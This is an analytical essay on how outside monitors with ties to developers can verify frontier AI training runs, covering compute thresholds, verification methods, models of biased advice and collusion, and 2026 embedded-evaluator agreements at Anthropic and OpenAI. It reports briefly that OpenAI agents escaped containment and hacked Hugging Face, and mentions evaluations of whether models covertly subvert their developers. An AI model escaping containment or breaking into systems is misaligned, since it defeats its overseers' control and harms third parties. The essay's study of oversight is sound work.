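# Verifying frontier AI training runs with monitors that are not neutral

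## What a monitor of a training run has to find out

Verifying AI training runs means checking from outside whether the developers of the most capable AI systems follow the rules on how to build them. A developer may be a company or a state laboratory. The monitor, which gathers evidence and reports on it, may be a person, an organisation or a government. Such rules are recent. A few American states and the European Union have them for companies, and researchers have sketched treaties that would bind states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that states can sometimes reach such treaties only if they can check compliance.

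Neutral monitors are scarce. Most people with the skill to check a training run work for the developers, sell to them or compete with them, and the governments best able to inspect a foreign data centre are mostly rivals or allies of the country it is in. A tie is a link that gives the monitor a stake in the result. A tie can compromise different parts of the check, depending on what the monitor is looking for.

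### The run and its size

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or develops it further. It gradually adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. Thousands of specialised chips work together, in one data centre or several, usually for months. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks repeatedly (each attempt is a "rollout"), a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights. A checkpoint is a record of the run and also a working model, so a rule that applies only after training ends may come too late.

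The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate this number before training, and it is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do, since the most capable models tend to come from the largest runs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes later fine-tuning and modification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, so a monitor has to keep counting after pre-training ends. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold, but Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that it covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's threshold is 10^25, as Rijo (2026)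 explains in *Explaining frontier model*. All three laws allow runs above the threshold but attach duties to them, such as publishing a safety plan.

The research group Epoch AI measures the world's AI computing power in Nvidia H100s, chips that can each perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on paper, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to reach California's line of 10^26 operations, and ten thousand would need 58 days. Real runs take several times longer, because training mostly uses more precise numbers than the 8-bit ones behind that figure, and chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, most of them outside the leading laboratories. A run at the legal line could therefore fit on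 one two-thousandth of the world's stock.

### Declared runs and hidden runs

Unlike an engineer testing a program, an outside monitor does not control the machine that the program runs on. As Trager (2025) puts it in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, someone else operates the system and only signals that it complies. The monitor therefore has to find out whether each declared run follows the rules and whether there are any undeclared runs.

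*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides each question in two. A declaration can be false, or it can be accurate and describe a breach. An undeclared run can be hidden in a data centre the monitor knows about or in one it doesn't. A cheat needs only one of these four routes and will choose the least guarded, so a monitor is roughly as good as its coverage of that route.

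*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by whose permission the monitor needs, which is a more informative order for considering a monitor's ties.

| Evidence | Question it helps with | What it shows | Who must grant access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Hidden runs | Where large sites stand, how they grow and how much heat they give off | Nobody |
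| Power use | Both | Roughly how much computing a site does | The site's owner for meters indoors; nobody, if a state can read the grid by its own means |
| Chip counts | Both | How many AI chips a site holds, and so the largest run it could carry out | The site's owner and, abroad, its government |
| Network measurements | Both | How much data the chips exchange, which is far more in most training than in answering users | The site's owner, who must let the monitor attach a device |
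| Logs | Declared runs | Which jobs the chips ran and when, if the logs are honest | The developer or its cloud company |
| Rerunning part of a declared workload | Declared runs | Whether the declared code and data really give the declared result | The developer, who must supply code, data and checkpoints |
| Staff interviews | Both | What insiders know of false declarations or secret work | The employer or government, unless a whistleblower comes forward unasked |

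The evidence a monitor can gather without permission mostly shows where the computers are. To find out what they compute, the monitor needs help from the party under suspicion. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University.

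Training leaves one obvious trace, which is that chips working on the same model must keep exchanging updates. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives about 400 gigabytes a second for the fast links between server racks, and estimates that a rack answering users needs only about 20 kilobytes a second of incoming text. The difference is smaller in reinforcement learning, because much of the work is generating rollouts, which is the same operation as answering users.

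Logs and reruns work best together, in a method that researchers call compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the steps. The data centre keeps a register of its jobs. The monitor reruns some of them in a facility that both sides trust, to see whether the register is honest, and then adds up the chip-hours and asks whether enough remain unexplained for a forbidden run. (In the design set out in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the developer commits to its records in advance and the monitor picks afterwards, at random, which ones to open.)

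A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If a monitor can vouch for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. A training run of 10^26 operations takes at least 14 million chip-hours, so one site would need more than three years to accumulate enough unexplained chip-hours for it, but twenty such sites together would need about two months. This is why Scher and Thiergart worry about distributed training, which joins many modest sites into one run, and why they would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres.

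Many of these methods are unfinished. Scher and Thiergart call a shared facility that both sides trust "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the hardware-based methods until research advances. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a May 2026 workshop where more than a hundred researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a developer's weights or infrastructure. A researcher replying to comments on *A system overview* advised starting with checks on models in use, and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. For now, then, a monitor depends largely on what people tell it and on the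 access it is given, and its ties affect both.

### Verifying a run and evaluating a model

Auditing a finished model differs from verifying a training run. An evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance whether it would help a novice make a weapon. Verifying a run means finding out how the model was made and whether there are others. Baker and colleagues point out that a monitor with a perfect set of tests could still be unaware of hidden models that should be tested.

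The opposite failure is just as possible. A monitor may establish beyond doubt that a run stayed under 10^26 operations and still have no idea whether the model is dangerous. The tests that would settle it lag behind. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute where both worked, states that in 2026 the abilities of AI models were still outpacing evaluators' means of testing them. (MIRI believes that AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has a stake of its own, but developers say much the same about the tests.)

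A developer could hand over a weaker model than the one it trained, so an evaluator needs verification that the weights under test came from the run. Rules can also make evaluation depend on verification. Baker and colleagues imagine a rule that a model must be tested each time its training passes a set number of operations. Without a reliable count, nobody could tell whether a test was due.

### From access to penalty

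When a developer breaks a rule, enforcement takes five steps: the monitor gets access, notices the breach and reports it, others believe the report, and a penalty follows. Each step depends on the one before it, and a monitor's ties to an interested party can cause any of them to fail.

The monitored party usually grants access, so it can choose friendly monitors and keep out hostile ones. Often a third party has to grant access as well. Cloud partners own nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a monitor who wants to read a power meter may need the consent of a company that earns money from the run.

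Noticing a breach takes skill and a willingness to find one. A monitor who would rather not find a breach can avoid asking awkward questions without ever lying. One who hopes to find a breach will look harder, but may also see breaches that are not there. Some monitors can see only part of a developer's computing. For example, Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as Willison (2026) notes from the company's presentation to investors, so no single chip maker could account for all of its computing.

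A monitor that reports what it finds may not be invited back. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). This is one person's account, though a frank one from someone who works in the field.

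A rival's accusation is easy to dismiss, because a rival might make it whether or not it were true. The same accusation is hard to dismiss when it comes from a friend of the accused, but a friend is less likely to make it. Evidence from spying is also hard for third parties to check, which Baker and colleagues list among its drawbacks.

The monitor rarely decides the penalty. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the United Nations Security Council. In California, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Whoever decides the penalty may have ties that the monitor lacks. For example, a government may hesitate to punish a company whose models its own agencies use.

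All of this assumes that a rule covers the event. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, so the law did not require a report even though the break-in was public knowledge.

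### The monitors and their ties

A monitor is sympathetic if it gains from a finding that the monitored party complied, adverse if it gains from a finding of breach, and neutral if it has no stake in the result. A stake can come from ties such as pay, appointment, access, ownership, alliance and rivalry, and one monitor may have several ties that conflict.

| Monitor | Main ties | Likely leaning |
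|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Pay, career, loyalty | Sympathetic, apart from the occasional whistleblower |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Fees, appointment, continued access | Sympathetic |
| Competing laboratories | Rivalry, and a shared wish for light rules | Adverse on a single case, sympathetic on the rules |
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Sales, investment, sometimes rival models of their own | Mixed |
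| The developer's home government | Public safety, national advantage, its own use of the models | Mixed |
| A rival state | Rivalry, interest in the secrets it might see | Adverse |
| An allied state | Alliance | Sympathetic |
| An international body | Staff, money and intelligence from member states | Depends on which states |

Under SB 53, the home government does the checking. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch". The pool of experts is small, and they move between employers. Of the writers and advisers credited in *Trust but Verify*, one has since gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident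 reports under SB 53.

Other states rely on private auditors. Illinois will have yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. In September 2026, California passed laws on who may call themselves an AI auditor, which come close to defining in law what counts as a tie. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not take a job where a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably impair their objectivity. They also may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the same matter at the developer in the past twelve months.

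The same laws do not require developers to have an audit. Developers still decide whether to invite an auditor and which one, so the laws leave the tie that Saurous described unchanged. In November 2026, a state panel proposed that officials might assign the auditors, CalMatters reported. The proposals would also require licensed verifiers to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Both ideas need the legislature's approval.

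## How a monitor's interests change the value of its reports

California's auditor rules treat a tie as grounds for disqualification. Economists and political scientists have studied biased advice since the 1980s, and their findings are more mixed. A reader who knows which way a monitor leans can correct for it, and a report that goes against that leaning can be more informative than the same report from someone without ties. Problems arise when the reader misjudges the leaning, or when the monitor anticipates the reader's corrections and words its report accordingly.

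### What an accusation or a clearance is worth

Suppose several states have agreed to cap the size of training runs, and an observer initially puts the chance that a given state has exceeded the cap at 10 per cent. A neutral monitor would report 80 per cent of real breaches and falsely accuse 5 per cent of compliant states. A sympathetic monitor, who reports only when the evidence is overwhelming, would report 20 per cent of breaches and falsely accuse 1 per cent of compliant states. An adverse monitor, who reports at any hint of a breach, would report 95 per cent of breaches but falsely accuse 40 per cent of compliant states. These figures are illustrative.

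Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of a breach after a report. After an alarm from the neutral monitor, this is the chance of a breach and an alarm together, divided by the chance of an alarm from any cause: (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64. Counting cases among 1,000 such states, of which 100 have cheated and 900 have not, gives the same results.

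| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of a breach after an alarm | Breaches among its silences | Chance of a breach after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 45 | 64% | 20 of 875 | 2.3% |
| Sympathetic | 20 | 9 | 69% | 80 of 971 | 8.2% |
| Adverse | 95 | 360 | 21% | 5 of 545 | 0.9% |

The rival catches nearly every breach, but its accusations are more likely to be wrong than right. How strongly an accusation points to a breach depends on how much more often the monitor accuses the guilty than the innocent. That ratio is 20 to 1 for the friend, 16 to 1 for the neutral monitor and less than 2.5 to 1 for the rival. The order is reversed when a monitor reports no breach. If a rival has looked hard and found nothing, a breach is very unlikely, while a friend's silence barely lowers the observer's original estimate of 10 per cent. A friend's accusation and a rival's clearance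 are therefore the strongest evidence, although the friend accuses so rarely that it leaves 80 of the 100 breaches unreported.

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled when a rational decision maker should prefer a biased adviser. Advice in the model is imperfect, as when an adviser reduces a thick dossier to a yes or no. Under reasonable conditions, the decision maker does best with an adviser who shares their initial leaning, even if biased advice is no easier to get than any other kind. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy. When an adviser known to favour a policy warns against it, a leader learns something they could not learn from a neutral adviser's warning.

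In the example, which monitor is most useful depends on what the observer would do without any report. A government that trusts the accused state, and will act only if a breach is more likely than not, would ignore the rival's alarm but act on the friend's. A suspicious government might stay in the treaty only if the chance of a breach is under 2 per cent. Only the rival's silence would persuade it, because the chance is still 2.3 per cent after the neutral monitor's silence and higher after the friend's. For governments between these extremes, the neutral monitor is the most useful because its alarms and its silence are both informative.

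Calvert's argument assumes that the reader knows the adviser's leaning. An observer who mistakes the friend for a neutral monitor will infer a 2.3 per cent risk from its silence when the true figure is 8.2 per cent. One who mistakes the rival for a neutral monitor will infer a 64 per cent risk from its alarm when the true figure is 21 per cent. Publishing a monitor's ties is therefore useful even when nobody can remove them. The argument also assumes that the adviser applies its own standard honestly. A friend could instead accuse its ally of something trivial so that its later clearances are believed.

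### Why a party with no favourite may not be believed

Calvert's adviser does not think ahead to what the advice will cause. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) considers one who does, a mediator in an international dispute, and the problem also applies to monitors. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to mediate impartially, though he sympathised with Britain. His envoy warned the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would go to war. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Victor Chernomyrdin gave the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic a similar warning about a NATO invasion, and Milosevic backed down. Russia was on Serbia's side, so Milosevic had less reason to suspect a bluff.

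In Kydd's model, one side makes a demand without knowing how costly the other side would find a war. The mediator has a hint about this cost and can report it truthfully or lie. In the working version, Kydd (2002), the illustrative numbers make the hint right 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the hint suggests that the opponent does not want to fight. If the mediator reports this, the first side raises its demand, and by the paper's formulas the chance of war is 20 per cent. If the mediator lies and says the opponent is ready to fight, the first side demands less and the chance of war falls to about 3 per cent.

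A mediator who cares only about peace will give the same warning whatever it knows, so a listener who realises this will ignore it. To be believed, the mediator must also want the listener to get a good deal. Under the formulas, if the listener's stake in the dispute is 1, the mediator is credible when its stake is between about 0.8 and 1.4. A mediator with a stake above that range is keener than the listener to press on, and would urge it to do so when it should hold back.

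Inspectors who believe that their treaty prevents a war have a motive to report compliance whatever they find, because a finding of breach could end the treaty. A suspicious government will therefore give less weight to their reports of compliance. A monitor must be impartial about what it finds as well as between the parties, and an organisation that exists to keep an agreement alive usually prefers to find compliance.

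Kydd allows for exceptions. A mediator may tell the truth to protect its reputation if people can later check its statements. This should work better for monitors than for mediators, because a later inspection might settle the size of a past training run, whereas nobody can be sure who would have fought in a war that did not happen. A mediator with no stake can also help when both sides are uncertain about the same fact, but this exception is of little use here because the monitored party already knows how big its run was.

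The result holds up less well in other settings. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, looks at mediators who try to build trust between two parties in a single round. A mediator biased towards one side fails, as does one interested only in cooperation. To be credible, a mediator needs moderate preferences on the issue itself or a reputation for honesty to protect. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that lying is riskier for democratic governments that mediate, because a free press is more likely to expose them. There is also some evidence that a friendly mediator can restrain the side it favours. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which the challenger did worse when it was allied to the mediator. That fits the original model, but an ally can also restrain the challenger by threatening to withhold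 help, which doesn't depend on the information it provides.

### Evidence that others can check

Kydd's mediators offer only what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that require nothing of the speaker and that the listener cannot check. The situation changes when the speaker can show proof. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask when a decision maker can learn the truth from people who want a particular decision and who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

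A single interested party may then be enough. If each developer can either prove the exact size of its training run or say nothing, the developer with the smallest run will prove it, because observers would otherwise assume its run was larger. The developer with the next smallest run then has the same reason to prove its size, and so on, until only the developers with the largest runs stay silent. A sceptical observer can therefore treat a refusal to show evidence as an admission of a large run, without needing a rival to expose it.

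This unravelling depends on an observer who is sceptical, knows what the developer wants and knows what evidence it could produce. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the observer is naive or poorly informed, competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out the information either, although it can help when their interests are sufficiently opposed. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines an observer who is unsure what the speaker knows. Unravelling then stops, because silence may mean ignorance. In a training run, a monitor's silence could mean that it found nothing or that the developer kept it away from the logs. The monitor can remove some of that doubt by publishing what it was allowed to see as well as what it found.

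A party may also have an innocent reason to withhold evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspections even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, as Milgrom and Roberts's argument would suggest. The officials were wrong, because Iraq's leaders obstructed the inspections out of fear of what else the inspectors would see.

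Records of a training run can be faked, but faking them takes work. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models a law under which a party's fine depends on the evidence it presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. An honest developer hands over the logs it already has, while a cheat must invent months of logs consistent enough to pass a rerun of randomly chosen parts. This difference in cost deters cheating, and Sanchirico concludes that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice even where it exists. That is encouraging for monitors who may have to work with imperfect logs for years.

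### The chance of a report that people believe

Deterrence depends on the probability, q, that a breach leads to a report that others believe and act on. Suppose a successful breach is worth 1 to a developer, and a developer that is caught loses that gain and suffers a penalty of 3. Ignoring false alarms for now, the expected value of cheating is (1 − q) × 1 − q × 3, or 1 − 4q, so cheating is worthwhile unless q exceeds 25 per cent. In general, deterrence requires q to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. A developer that hides a copy of the forbidden model keeps its gain even after being penalised, which raises the threshold to 33 per cent.

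The neutral monitor, at 80 per cent, is far above the threshold for deterrence. The sympathetic monitor, at 20 per cent, is below it, even though its accusations are the most convincing of the three. Deterrence with this monitor alone would require a penalty of more than 4.

The adverse monitor reports 95 per cent of breaches, but when it raises an alarm, the chance of a breach is only 21 per cent. A council that needs better than even odds will therefore not act on its alarms without checkable evidence. If the monitor can prove just 27 per cent of the breaches it reports, the chance that a breach leads to a credited report is just over 25 per cent, and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

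Believing the rival without proof would be worse than ignoring it. A compliant state would then face a 40 per cent chance of a penalty of 3, an expected loss of 1.2, which is more than it could gain by cheating. It would have little reason to join the agreement. Requiring proof also avoids this problem, because a rival cannot prove a breach that did not happen unless it can forge the evidence.

Negotiators who distrust each other's monitors sometimes put one from each side on a panel and require them to agree, as some armistice commissions have done. If the friend and the rival err independently, the panel reports 0.95 × 0.20 = 19 per cent of breaches. Its accusations are reliable, since it accuses only 0.4 per cent of compliant states and the chance of a breach after a joint alarm is 84 per cent. But cheating is still worthwhile, because the panel misses about four breaches in five. Even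 if the two monitors' errors were correlated, the panel could never report more breaches than its more reluctant member. Letting either member raise the alarm alone would lift detection to 96 per cent, but it would also lift false alarms to 41 per cent, and the council would again have to decide whether to believe the rival.

### Buying silence and paying for a search

These rates all assume the monitor's behaviour is fixed, but the monitored party can try to change it. In the example, a cheat that is caught ends up 4 units worse off than one that escapes, so it would pay a monitor up to 4 units to keep quiet. Jean Tirole analysed this kind of bargain in 1986, in a model of an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof about the agent, and it can suppress proof but not forge it. To keep the supervisor honest, the principal must either make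 revealing the proof worth at least as much as the agent would pay to hide it, or reduce what the agent stands to lose. Heavier penalties therefore also increase the bribe the agent is willing to pay.

Collusion between a developer and a monitor works only if both keep a deal that no court would enforce. The deal need not involve money. An evaluator who hopes for access to next year's models is already receiving something of value, which is the "soft pressure" that Saurous of METR described. Collusion gets harder when several monitors hold the same proof, because the developer would have to win over all of them.

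In Tirole's model, the supervisor makes a deal with the agent after finding evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a deal made before monitoring, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. This is harder to punish because there is no suppressed evidence to discover later. They find that the principal can disregard this earlier kind of deal when monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Monitoring of training runs is some way from meeting that condition.

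Even an honest monitor has to be willing to search for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why a single impartial investigator can be difficult to motivate. Suppose a decision maker can move in one direction, move in the other or leave things as they are, and can reward an investigator only according to the decision. Finding strong evidence on both sides leads to no change, just as finding none does, so the decision maker cannot reward an investigator who searched thoroughly and found both without also rewarding one who did not search. Using two advocates, each paid when its own side wins, avoids this problem. One looks for evidence that the training run broke the cap, and the other looks for evidence that it did not.

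The argument assumes that pay depends on the decision and that the two sides can search for evidence separately. *Partisan Advocates* relaxes the first assumption by letting rewards depend on the information, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. But an advocate will still hide evidence that hurts its cause, and the two sides may not have equal access to evidence. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, shows that when evidence becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary collects less and the other collects more. Subjects in their laboratory test behaved much as predicted, with mistakes in about 15 per cent of cases. In a dispute over a training run, if the developer's allies can enter the data centre while its rival has to buy satellite images, the allies would do most of the searching, and they would look for evidence that clears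 the developer.

### What a monitor learns besides the breach

Giving the rival better access would even things up, but a rival can use what it sees. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, make this transparency-security trade-off the main obstacle to arms control. In their model one state may arm in secret, and the other may monitor it and respond with war or with arms of its own. A deal without cooperative monitoring can hold only if

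δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. Arming costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and success is worth G more than being caught and punished. The left side is what the cheat stands to lose. S is the value that the deal creates, which the cheat can receive as a reward for complying. It loses this reward if the arming succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if the arming fails but the monitor detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts next period's payoffs. As in the simpler example, cheating is worthwhile if the detection probability is below some minimum.

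Inspections make cheating easier to detect, so a state can provide the minimum openness the other side needs by allowing more of them. But inspections may also show the other side where to strike, which makes breaking the deal more attractive to the inspecting state. Beyond some maximum level of openness, the inspected state is no longer safe. A deal is possible only if the minimum that assures one side is below the maximum that the other can tolerate. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this danger a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect.

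The model assumes that monitoring costs almost nothing, that both states know all the pay-offs and that there are no false alarms. A modest rate of false alarms would not overturn the results, but more of them would make a deal harder to sustain, for the same reason as in the case above of a rival whose reports are believed.

History supports the theory well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections because spies could easily detect a battleship during the years it took to build. They did not limit armies or air forces, where civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be turned to military use and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed its military weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain feared this would be discovered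 by France, a friendly power that relied on its guarantee against a German attack. So even a sympathetic monitor can learn more than the inspected country wants it to know.

Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three cases, which also include Iraq and the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of arming over the past two centuries. The trade-off was therefore present in some very large races, but that does not show that removing it would have ended them, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics.

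This trade-off is awkward for AI because the same data centre can serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a set size. A monitor checking a run could also learn from the evidence how fast a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its training. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology which improves monitoring can make agreements harder to reach if it also improves espionage. Daley adds that the monitored state must worry about what a rival's future AI systems will infer from data stored today. The state then restricts its data, which raises doubts about its compliance and leads sceptics on the other side to demand more access.

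A monitor's ties affect both sides of this trade-off between reassurance and secrecy. A rival's inspectors may notice more but also pass more to their own government. A friend's inspectors are usually safer to admit but less likely to reassure anyone else. Coe and Vaynman consider a third party that would see everything and report only whether the state had complied, which in principle would avoid the problem. In practice, both sides would have to trust it to report a breach and to keep the other side's spies out of its ranks. The United States reportedly used the United Nations inspectors in Iraq to gather its own intelligence.

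## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. These evaluators closely resemble the third party that Coe and Vaynman imagined, which would see a great deal and pass on only what outsiders need to know. Readers of their reports get the conclusions without much of the evidence, so an evaluator's ties to its host matter more than they would if anyone could check its work.

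### From a pledge to a deadline

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We must pace the frontier", urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to admit evaluators with employee-level access.

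In late September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in the newsletter thezvi. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not visibly sign. When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, President Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

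The accord is weaker than the two pledges because it has no rule on what the outside evaluator may see or publish. A board committee is not much of a safeguard by itself either. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI already had one when its agents hacked Hugging Face, and that the committee either did not hear what it needed to or did not act.

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, as CNA reported, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow piece of work.

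### What Anthropic agreed to

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's newest models and their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the two companies jointly promote Anthropic's products to other businesses.

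Anthropic's arrangement with METR came four weeks later and has much stronger terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture. It says it will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when they are essential to an assessment.

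Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly that a redaction is excessive, as long as it does not reveal the withheld text.

These terms apply to the third and highest tier of evaluators. Evaluators in the second tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture was still negotiating its terms in October.

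In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it expects evaluators to be independent, which means holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR comes fairly close to this standard. Accenture fits it less well, because Anthropic pays the firm directly and supplies tools that its staff use, though one client's fees matter less to a firm of that size than to a small non-profit. Anthropic says that money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying directly because neither exists yet.

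### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of assessments. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit, examines how models behave, and Goodfire, a company, analyses their internal workings. The table compares the agreements' terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in a later issue of thezvi, with those NDTV reported for Anthropic.

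| Evaluator and host | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six | Close to an employee's, without architecture or customer data | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Testing models and safeguards | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
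| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developer; six people for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records of that run | Not announced in detail |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, tests and results | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
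| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysing models' internals during training runs | Embedded researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

Apollo's contract has the most detailed rules. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, and Apollo can suggest names.

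Apollo can publish what those employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. By the logic of Milgrom and Roberts, a sceptical reader could treat the refusal as a bad sign. But OpenAI might refuse because the statement was wrong or would reveal a trade secret, and readers cannot tell which reason applies.

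Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he says they do not fulfil Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He says Goodfire's part looks like contract work for OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called METR's assignment extremely narrow. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the assignment covers less than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

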